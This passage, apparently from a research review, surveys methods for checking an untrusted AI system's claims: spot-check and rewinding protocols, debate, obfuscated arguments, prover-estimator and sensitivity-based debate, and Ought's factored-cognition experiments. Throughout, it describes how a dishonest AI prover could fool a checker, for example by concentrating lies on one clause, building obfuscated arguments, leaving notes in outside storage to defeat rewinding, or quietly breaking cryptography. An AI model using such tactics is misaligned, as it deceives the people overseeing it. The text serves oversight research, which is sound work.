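1. The AI system carries out the whole computation and lists every question and answer.
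2. It sends the checker a short fingerprint of the list.
3. It gives a short proof that it has a list with this fingerprint, that the computation asks exactly those questions, and that the answers lead to the claimed conclusion.
4. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, and the AI system reveals them.
5. A person answers the questions in those entries, and the checker rejects the claim if any answer differs.

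With ε = 1%, the checker examines 200 entries and has about a 13% chance of missing all the false answers. Repeating the protocol reduces this chance.

In both versions, the checker needs a description of the computation, including the rules that generate the questions. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when the checker has no such description, as when people train an AI system to do something they don't know how to do themselves. The checker would lack such a description for many superhuman arguments.

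### An oracle that needs only one query

Chen and colleagues also consider oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. For these oracles, one query is enough, and the computation doesn't have to be robust.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and the computation asks it about 3 and then 5. The AI system writes the questions as the line G(i) = 2i + 1, which equals 3 at i = 1 and 5 at i = 2. The true answers are the values of F(i) = (2i + 1)². To report 26 instead of 25 for the second question, the AI system must use a different polynomial, such as F(i) + i − 1. The AI system commits to G and its answer polynomial, and the checker then picks a random number, say 10. The question there is G(10) = 21. The oracle answers 37, but the false polynomial gives 46, so the checker rejects the claim. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two of the 101 points,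 so a false polynomial of this kind has at most a 2% chance of going undetected.

The original computation never queried the oracle at 21, so the oracle must be able to answer queries that the computation didn't need. A database can do this once someone has extended it to a polynomial, and Chen and colleagues suggest the web as an example. A lawyer can't, for the same reason that she can't judge a contract with x₁ = 5. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. But if such a model replaced the lawyer, the checker would be verifying the model's outputs instead of her judgements.

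### Rewinding the prover

The fingerprint protocol relies on cryptography to stop the AI system from changing its list after it learns which entries the checker wants. Guan and colleagues instead use the fact that an AI system is software, so the checker can save a copy of the system's state and restore it later.

In a *rewindable interactive proof*, the AI system prepares a long encoded record of the whole computation but keeps it. The checker saves the system's state at that point, then asks for one symbol of the record at a time, restoring the saved state before each new request. The AI system has no memory of the other requests, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. The checker uses the symbols to confirm that the record is consistent and to recover a random sample of the questions and answers it contains, which a person then checks.

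This works only if restoring the state erases what happened after it was saved. The checker must control the machine and save everything that could affect the system's answers, including the source of its random choices. Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the AI system can use storage outside the saved state. An agent that can write to a file or a website could leave notes to read after being restored. The theory also leaves out the work of saving and restoring, whereas a real model's state has to be copied every time.

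Guan and colleagues measured how many queries the checker needs in their protocol, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier, not a person. It took six bright pixels from an image and output whether they matched a proposed digit. Each computation ran the classifier on between 256 and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) random sets of six pixels and reported whether most of the answers were yes. The checker needed a median of about 76 queries, with little change from the smallest computations to the largest. The number is low because the median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32. If 31% of the answers must be false, each random check has a 69% chance of missing them, and the chance that 77 checks all miss them is less than one in two trillion.

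The savings in computing time were smaller. For the largest computations, the checker took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long. But the direct run was unusually fast because the classifier's answers had been stored in a table beforehand.

Guan and colleagues also point out that the checker did not need a prover in this experiment. The majorities were so large that the checker could have found the answer by querying the classifier on a similar number of random pixel sets. The protocol is more useful when the computation processes the classifier's answers further, or when later questions depend on earlier answers, and the experiment included neither.

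### Which assumption is safer?

A protocol has *statistical soundness* if it protects the checker even against a prover with unlimited computing power. With *computational soundness*, the protection holds only against provers that can't break the cryptography. The ways around the impossibility theorem differ in this respect and in what else they require:

| Method | What must be true | Oracle queries by the checker | Protection against false claims |
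|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | One debater is honest and capable | A constant number | Depends on the honest debater |
| Signed answers | The oracle has signed every answer | None | Computational |
| Checksums | The computation is ε-robust | About 1/ε for each level | Statistical |
| Fingerprint | The computation is ε-robust | About 1/ε | Computational |
| Rewinding | The computation is ε-robust, and the checker controls the prover's state | About 1/ε | Statistical |
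| Polynomial oracle | The oracle is a polynomial of low degree | One | Computational |

Guan and colleagues argue that recent AI discoveries make it riskier to rely on cryptography. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a proof that Lean checked. In a preprint from the same month, Akshima and colleagues took the refutation as given and used it to derive a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty many cryptographic systems depend on. Other assumptions, such as the security of hash functions, may survive. But an untrusted AI system that can outperform human mathematicians is the kind of prover that might break them without telling anyone.

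Rewinding replaces this mathematical risk with the practical risk that the AI system has somewhere to hide information. A developer can reduce that risk by cutting off the machine's network access and storage, which is easier during training than when an agent is working on the open internet. Avoiding cryptography also saves computation. When Guan and colleagues adapted an existing proof system for ordinary computations to use rewinding, its prover ran about twice as fast.

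### Does asking several people make a claim robust?

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that one mistake could overturn isn't very trustworthy. They suggest that rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust.

How much the checker must re-examine depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose three lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses, a majority decides each clause, and the contract passes only if every clause does. If all three would reject only clause 613, the AI system can get the contract accepted by misreporting two of their answers. To have a 95% chance of finding a lie, the checker must re-examine about 2,300 of the 3,000 answers, compared with 950 when one lawyer judged each clause. With 101 lawyers per clause, the number rises to about 5,800. Majority voting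 protects against random mistakes because they fall on different clauses, but a dishonest AI system can put all its lies on the same clause.

Broader questions don't help either. The checker could ask whether a random group of 100 clauses is free of problems. If the contract had one bad clause, 10% of the groups would include it, so checking 29 groups would give a 95% chance of catching a lie. But those groups contain 2,900 clauses, almost three times as many as the contract.

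Asking many people makes a conclusion more robust to misreporting when the conclusion depends on a broad majority. If 80% of 1,000 readers consider a summary misleading, an AI system must misreport more than 30% of the answers to claim that most readers don't. If only 51% do, misreporting just over 1% is enough.

A tree of majority votes becomes less robust as it gets deeper. A tree with ten levels, in which each claim depends on the majority of three subclaims, has 59,049 leaves. If people would answer "no" at every leaf, the AI system can still get a "yes" at the top with 1,024 false answers, or 1.7% of the total, by falsifying two of the three subclaims under each claim it falsifies. The checker has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these false answers by checking 172 random leaves. In an "all true" tree of the same size, a single false answer can decide the outcome, so the checker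 would need to check far more leaves to have the same chance of finding it.

Errors that readers share are a different problem, because they can arise even when the AI system doesn't lie. A spot check won't catch them, because it only tests whether the system has correctly reported what people would say, which the theory treats as the truth. Suppose each reader misjudges 10% of clauses. If their errors are independent, a majority of nine readers will be wrong on fewer than one in a thousand clauses. But if half of those errors come from wording that misleads nearly everyone, the majority will still misjudge about 5% of clauses, however many people read them. An AI system that writes the clauses could raise that rate by choosing such wording more often.

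The MNIST experiment could have produced confident mistakes of this kind, but Guan and colleagues used only images for which the majority vote accepted the correct digit. If a handwritten 4 looks like a 9 in most sets of six pixels, the vote for 9 can be as lopsided as a vote for the correct digit, and the checker would confirm it with about as many queries.

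## Can anyone find the flawed step in a long argument?

Random spot checks work when a false conclusion needs many false answers to support it. When one false step is enough, the judge depends on Bob to point it out. Many theorems about debate assume that Bob has unlimited computing power and can therefore find the false step. In 2019, a research team at OpenAI began testing debate with people in all three roles. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose error the honest debater couldn't locate, even when both knew the conclusion was wrong.

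### Debates about melting ice

The debaters argued over questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and a judge who didn't know the physics chose between them. The researchers eventually picked judges who answered every question correctly on a short critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

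In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues aimed for judges to decide correctly more than 90% of the time, spending at most ten minutes on each debate. The early debates, in which people wrote whatever they liked, didn't work reliably even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

One cause was ambiguity, which let a dishonest debater change what a term meant when challenged. For example, the debater might argue that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the edge of the tub. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together don't, and the spill depends on the total. The dishonest debater can say "the iceberg" means only the ice if the honest debater disputes the increase, and the ice and air together if the honest debater disputes the spill.

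The researchers changed the rules to deal with this and several other tricks:

- **Evasion:** Each debater states a few short claims and objections, and the next round is about only one of them.
- **Ambiguity:** A debater can question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning.
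- **True claims with a misleading implication:** The debaters can argue about whether the claims support the answer.
- **False precision:** Debaters score points for accurate probabilities. Otherwise, someone who says 99.99% when the right figure is 98% would win 98% of the time.
- **Stalling:** A debater pays a small part of their score to choose the topic of the next round.

Developers can copy an AI system but not a person, so the researchers suggested that in human debates, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could answer the questions.

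### A flaw that neither side can find

None of these rules helped with a problem that first appeared in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

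Barnes and Christiano later described a general recipe for such obfuscated arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may be false.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those two claims in the same way.

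Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F, and nobody knows whether some statement A is true. She claims "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second is true by the rules of formal logic. So exactly one of the two claims is false, but Bob can't tell which.

She can then support A using another uncertain statement, B. Her two new claims are "if B, then A" and "if the previous claim holds, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Each round doubles the number of claims and still leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and Bob has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one by guessing.

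### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. There are fast tests that show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has factors. Neither can find them. Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime:

1. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice has to rule out factors of up to 309 digits. She splits this range in two and claims that neither part contains a factor.
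2. Bob knows that one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which one at every round, he could factor the number, so he has to guess.
3. Alice splits the part he chose, and they continue.
4. After about 1,000 rounds, one candidate remains. The judge divides RSA-2048 by it and almost certainly gets a remainder, so Alice wins.

Bob can make his own argument by presenting the fast test and a proof that it works. The proof consists of a lemma and a demonstration that the lemma makes the test reliable. Alice then responds as Bob does to her argument, saying that one of the steps must be wrong but she can't say which.

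The judge can't easily tell a sound argument from a flawed one. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, each present an argument with 10,000 steps, and the only false step is in Alice's. If the judge checks 100 random steps of each argument, the judge will find no mistakes in Bob's and has a 99% chance of finding none in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that finding an error in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so Alice's failure to find one counts against her. The judge couldn't make a comparison like this in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and one mistake could often ruin them. The researchers drew two of these honest arguments as trees, and each tree had about 30 claims even though less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99%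 confident to favour the honest side at the leaves.

They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must be either small enough for the debaters to search thoroughly or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. This reduces the class of claims that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class of claims with a proof of manageable length that a fast checker with coin tosses can verify. The debaters can support only claims that they have enough computing power to verify themselves.

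### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to accept this limit and make Alice write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) applies cross-examination to a computation that includes human judgements, so Alice also has to write down what people would answer. The paper shows that the judge needs only a constant number of human judgements. For a computation of T steps, an honest debater needs about T × log T steps and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

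Obfuscation fails here because Bob can see every step and predict how people would judge it. Alice can't defend her claim about RSA-2048 this way, because she would have to write out a division for every candidate factor. Bob's proof that the fast test works is short enough to write out.

In exchange, the protocol handles only arguments that the debaters can write out in a form that people could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a large change to a software project, where the AI programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. In ordinary debate, the two sides can examine just the part they dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that a very powerful AI system might carry out computations that have no human-checkable record of feasible length.

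A second version of their protocol allows for disagreement between people. Alice might estimate, for example, that 75% of readers would find a serious flaw in a study of caffeine and learning. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of readers and compares their answers with her estimate. This works only if small errors in these estimates don't change the final result much. If 100 people each answer yes or no, and each answer has a 1% chance of being recorded wrongly, the expected share of yes answers moves by at most one percentage point. But the answer to "did an odd number of people say yes?" has a 43% chance of being wrong.

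Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K points. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. Even for K = 1, the protocol with its published constants needs about 20 million answers on the disputed step. The researchers also used Lean to check a version with different constants.

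### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* removes the need to write everything out by giving Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to give reasonable odds on where it might be. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
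3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol randomly draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and applies the aggregator. Alice gains if the result differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the next round is about that.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

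The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and a tree of three levels, they are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Alice also gets a starting reward of 1/256 if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains none. Bob gives her main claim a probability of zero. He says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent, because the main claim needs all ten subclaims to be true. Alice can't give a better estimate for any range. If she bets that Bob is too pessimistic about one of them, she wins a little nine times in ten and loses nine times as much the tenth time, so she gains nothing on average.

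Bob has to say how the subclaims are correlated. If he called them independent and gave each a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true would be about 35%. That would contradict his estimate of zero for the main claim, and Alice could profit from the difference.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an obfuscated argument to a software change that puts all the logic into one giant function. A reviewer may be confident that the change contains bugs without knowing where they are. Under the paper's protocol, this confidence is enough for Bob to win.

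### Why honest arguments have to be stable

Now suppose Alice is honest and all ten of her subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities as before, saying that the main claim is certainly false and that one of the ten subclaims is false, with equal odds for each. Alice knows he is wrong, but the largest error she can find is ten percentage points. If the chosen subclaim splits into ten more, he can reduce his error to one point. With ρ = 4, the stakes grow fourfold at each level while his error shrinks tenfold, so in a deep tree Alice earns very little for being right.

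This is why completeness needs a *stable* decomposition, one in which small errors about the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. A claim decided by a clear majority has one. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. To deny the claim with certainty, Bob has to say that at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly over all 66, he is wrong by about 26 percentage points on each. His error shrinks less than fourfold, so the growing stakes eventually outweigh the reduction.

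Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If Alice makes a false claim using a delicate argument, Bob can still spread his doubt over the subclaims, and she can't gain from it. Instability therefore leads the protocol to reject true claims, but not to accept false ones. Developers can also detect this failure, because an honest Alice with a stable argument earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a tree with d levels. If her average reward after training is well below that, training hasn't worked.

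The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability. The original definition limited Bob's errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected one limits his errors in the overall probability of each subclaim. The two definitions differ when Bob's doubts are correlated. For example, he might say there is a 4% chance that 17 of the 66 supporting papers, chosen at random, all fail, and that otherwise none do. He then doubts each paper by only about 1%, but there is a 4% chance that the majority is lost. The corrected definition counts this as a small error in each subclaim, while the original counts it as a large one, because once one paper fails, the others become much more doubtful.

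The soundness theorem protects the judge on average over a set of questions, but not on every question. The computation Bob needs also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and a 90-digit number for 99. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. These corrections require knowing the true answers, so training would have to find such a Bob in some other way.

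The first attempt to train models on this protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with one to eight billion parameters to debate questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover barely changed, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether capable models could learn the protocol, because they used very small models and shallow debate trees and did not test obfuscated arguments.

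### Measuring how delicate an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers yes or no to each. If Bob can show that her argument is too delicate, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the last one.

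*Fractional block sensitivity* measures how delicate the argument is. A *block* is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them changed. Imagine a forger who changes one randomly chosen block each time and, to avoid notice, tries not to change any single answer often. If the best the forger can do is change each answer at most a fraction ε of the time, the sensitivity is 1/ε.

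Mathematically, it is the solution to a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. Give each block B a weight w_B of at least zero:

- **Maximise** the sum of all the weights w_B.
- **Constraint:** for each answer, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.

The same number is also the solution to a second program, which gives each answer i a weight t_i of at least zero:

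- **Minimise** the sum of all the weights t_i.
- **Constraint:** in every block, the weights of the answers add up to at least 1.

Bob picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight in the second program. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. The weights of these wrong answers add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to the sensitivity ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

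Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when most don't. She must then be lying about at least one sixth of all the papers, and those are among the two thirds she counts as support. Checking a random paper from that two thirds catches a lie with probability at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4, so the sensitivity is 4. If she counts 66 of 99 papers as support, it is 66/17, or just under 4.

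If Alice says only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one lie can create a false majority. The sensitivity is 50, and Bob has to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding the lie. An "all true" claim with n subclaims has sensitivity n for the same reason.

The sensitivity also depends on what Alice claims. If she says that a contract fails because clause 613 is unfair, only a change to her answer about that clause would reverse her conclusion. The sensitivity is 1, and Bob can go straight to the clause. If she says that all 1,000 clauses are fair, the sensitivity is 1,000.

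### The cost of a deeper tree

If the sensitivity is at most ρ at every split and the tree has d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each debate. With 99 subclaims at every split and ρ = 4, repeated debates cost far less than checking the whole tree:

| Levels | Leaves in the tree (99^d) | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance |
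|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 5 | About 9.5 billion | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |

Each debate ends with one human judgement. At three levels, the judge therefore makes 191 judgements instead of 970,299. Cross-examination would need only one judgement, but Alice would have to write out the entire tree and Bob would have to search it.

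The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works on every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob doesn't have to adapt to a particular Alice, which should make training more stable. However, he must solve the linear program. This is easy for a majority vote because of symmetry, but an arbitrary rule with q subclaims can have almost 2^q blocks.

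Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split and all the leaf questions are different, checking the claim takes a number of questions proportional to ρ^d. However the checker chooses its questions, it will rarely ask about some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion. After m questions, the probability of accepting a true claim can exceed the probability of accepting a suitably chosen false one by at most m/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this gap is at most 16 percentage points after ten questions. A checker needs at least 52 questions to be right 90% of the time on both the true claim and the false one.

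This limit holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and sees the whole tree. The count includes questions that Bob answers by predicting what people would say, so a capable Bob can save the judge's time only by doing more work himself.

The proof treats human judgement as an oracle, or black box. If someone had a complete description of how people judge claims, the algebraic methods behind IP = PSPACE might get around the limit. Li and colleagues think this is implausible but leave open whether a weaker relaxation could help.

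### When a correct argument is too delicate

A long mathematical proof is the hardest case for these protocols. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 10,000 necessary steps. If she presents it as one "all true" claim, the sensitivity is 10,000, so she immediately loses under a limit of 4.

She can get under the limit by repeatedly splitting the proof in half, because the claim "both halves are correct" has a sensitivity of only 2. After 14 splits, a single step remains. But Bob doesn't know which half contains a mistake, so he is guaranteed only a 1 in 16,384 chance of reaching a false step. For a 95% chance of catching one, the judge might need about 49,000 debates, almost five times the number of steps in the proof, so reading the whole proof would be quicker.

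Li and colleagues defend rejecting such arguments, saying that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of many imprecise judgements. This is convincing when the steps really are imprecise. If a person judges each of 10,000 steps correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance of making no mistakes is about 1 in 22,000. The judge would learn little even from checking every step, so a protocol loses little by rejecting the argument.

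Mathematical steps are different, because exact rules determine whether each one is valid. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for the rest. The judge then no longer has to trust thousands of human judgements, and the length of the proof matters much less.

This leaves claims that need both human judgement and a guarantee that nothing is wrong anywhere. A contract may be acceptable only if all 1,000 clauses are fair, and a software change may be safe only if no line contains a back door that a reviewer would object to. Debate can confirm a flaw that Alice already knows about, but it can't confirm that there are no flaws without a lot of effort. During training, a developer can tolerate rejecting some good work, but someone deciding whether to sign the contract still doesn't know whether every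 clause is fair.

In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but said it doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano started with. She saw two ways forward. One is that delicate arguments may be rarer than the experiments suggested, because honest debaters could have used more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown, using the original definition of stability, that enough independent evidence produces a stable argument. They acknowledged that a judge might struggle to tell whether even three pieces of evidence are independent.

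Barnes also suggests a protocol for detecting when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, so their failure to object to a proof is evidence that it is correct, whereas their failure to factor RSA-2048 is not evidence that it is prime. A protocol that could distinguish these cases would let the judge accept some long, delicate arguments without searching them at random for flaws.

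## What happened when people split arguments and problems among themselves?

Debate protocols start from a claim that someone has already split into pieces that people can judge. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can do the splitting themselves, even if each person sees only a small part of the task. Ought tested this in 2018 with a programming relay, and later ran an experiment in which people judged single steps of an argument. Crowdsourcing, where many online workers each do a small part of a larger job, also provides evidence.

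### A programming relay

The relay ran from September to November 2018 and used problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and started on the code. After ten minutes, a second player who had never seen the problem took over, then a third, until someone found the right answer.

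A total of 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for a combined 48 hours and solved four. One programmer working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours of solo work would have been enough to solve 32.

That comparison probably makes splitting look worse than it was. Fifteen of the 40 problems got five turns or fewer, which might not have been enough time for one person either. No control group worked alone on the same problems, and the players had little chance to develop good habits. Ought concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient than solo work for inexperienced players.

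The players' difficulties are more informative than the totals. Some opened a ten-page document full of earlier attempts, with no clear next step, and spent their whole turn reading it. Players made more progress when someone had left them a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Some players began labeling their notes so others would know what to skip, and some used their turns to tidy the document.

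The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 45,654. The task was to count the step numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9. The program recorded which digits had appeared, but one faulty line marked the first digit as missing. It would therefore have left out 9,876,543,210, whose only 9 comes first. The bug was still there when the last player finished. Ten minutes was too short for a player to understand the program and find the bug, but a player could probably have confirmed it quickly if someone had pointed to the line.

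The relay was an imperfect test of the hypothesis because the players worked in sequence and inherited everything earlier players had written. In a tree, each person gets a question that makes sense on its own. In 2019, Ought built software for work organized as a tree and moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of other people's work.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

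Ought published the main results in January 2020, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. For each argument, an expert read a whole Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

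The judges never saw the review or the whole argument. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. An "all true" rule, which Ought called *weakest-link*, combined these judgments. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

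The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The full trees had about four steps each, and each step received seven or eight judgements on average. Judges who saw only the main claim, with no evidence, did no better than chance, so any success with the trees came from the arguments and not from what the judges already knew about films.

The judges disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought needed a rule for combining their estimates. It took a chosen percentile of the estimates for each step and compared it with a pass mark. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 1st is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave. The choice made a large difference:

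| Percentile | Pass mark | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims that it classified correctly. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

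The top row is the most favourable because Ought chose the percentile and pass mark for it after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with a precision above 0.8. The precision of 0.91 is also based on only 11 accepted claims, ten of them true. Even if Ought had chosen both settings in advance, a sample that small would be compatible with a long-run precision of about 0.6.

The best settings nearly gave every judge a veto. If one judge thought a step very unlikely to hold, the whole claim was usually rejected. This worked better than taking the median estimate because the judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including those for claims the experts had written to be false. Chen and colleagues suggest majority answers as a safeguard, but these help when people make independent mistakes, and these judges often erred in the same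 direction.

### Why the judges made mistakes

Ought examined nine false claims that passed and 12 true claims that failed under less favourable settings. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims. One was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political, it criticised Chinese Communism, its reception was politically charged, and the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Together they seem to establish the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no sentence in the review describes what the argument lacks.

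That step was also too complicated for a leaf check, because the judge had to compare the exact wording of four subclaims with that of the conclusion. Complex steps contributed to eight of the nine wrongly accepted claims, often the same ones.

In other cases, the evidence needed for a rebuttal was elsewhere in the review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations offered as support showed the reviewer calling the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would have known that the reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the clues were scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal was limited to about 200.

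Judges also rejected true claims because the evidence was scattered across several sentences. One reviewer showed approval of a film by describing the small humiliations its heroine suffers, such as a stranger in a bar giving away the plot of the novel she is reading. The paragraph is favourable as a whole, though no single sentence in it reveals much about the film's quality. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. A larger tree could quote every sentence, but somebody would still have to judge their combined effect, which may require reading them together.

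The experts caused many of the other errors. Some of their main claims were neither clearly true nor clearly false, and some of their subclaims were more specific than the argument needed. Mistakes in building the trees contributed to eight of the 12 wrongly rejected claims.

### How accurate would a deeper tree have to be?

Ought hoped that a tree with five levels would eventually handle harder claims than a tree with two, perhaps about whole collections of books. The weakest-link rule makes this hard to achieve. In the most favourable analysis, 42% of true claims passed with about four steps each, as would happen if every step had an independent 81% chance of passing. A five-level tree that branched at the same rate would have about 150 steps, and at 81% per step practically no true claim would pass. At 99%, about 22% would. The steps in a deeper tree should be simpler, but their pass rate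 would have to rise to 99.4% for 42% of true claims to pass.

The experiment didn't show that a second level helped. With one level, in which judges compared the main claim directly with quotations, the best settings gave precision of 0.82, recall of 0.36 and accuracy of 0.65. The difference between one and two levels is too small to count as an improvement, and some judges of the two-level trees saw more text.

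The experiment is also weak evidence on whether people can plan a decomposition when they see only part of the problem. The experts had read the entire review before they built the tree, so only the judging was split. They were also Ought employees who chose claims they expected a two-level tree to support well. One person could read a review in a few minutes, so the experts never had to divide an argument that was too long for them. In the relay, by contrast, the players had to work out the next steps themselves without having time to understand the problem.

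### When someone else has made the plan

Working in small pieces can improve accuracy if the way to split the job is obvious. In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues gave each of 110 people one of three jobs: adding up the prices on a receipt, sorting seven lines of text, or transcribing about 30 seconds of speech. Each person did the job both whole and in pieces. In the split version of the receipt job, people saw one price at a time and added it to a running total. People made fewer mistakes on all three jobs when they worked in pieces, and 77% found the pieces easier, but adding and sorting took longer that way. Each person did all the pieces of their job, so no information could be lost between workers. Cheng and colleagues chose jobs that were easy to split, and pointed out that many complex tasks have no obvious structure to split along.

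A later experiment came closer to repeating the relay with a better plan. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza (2022) asked 28 developers to write part of an online shopping service. Fourteen worked alone in the usual way. The others formed two crowds of seven and worked on *microtasks*. Each microtask showed a developer one function and a description of what it should do, and the developer had 15 minutes to pick one missing behaviour, write a test for it and write the code.

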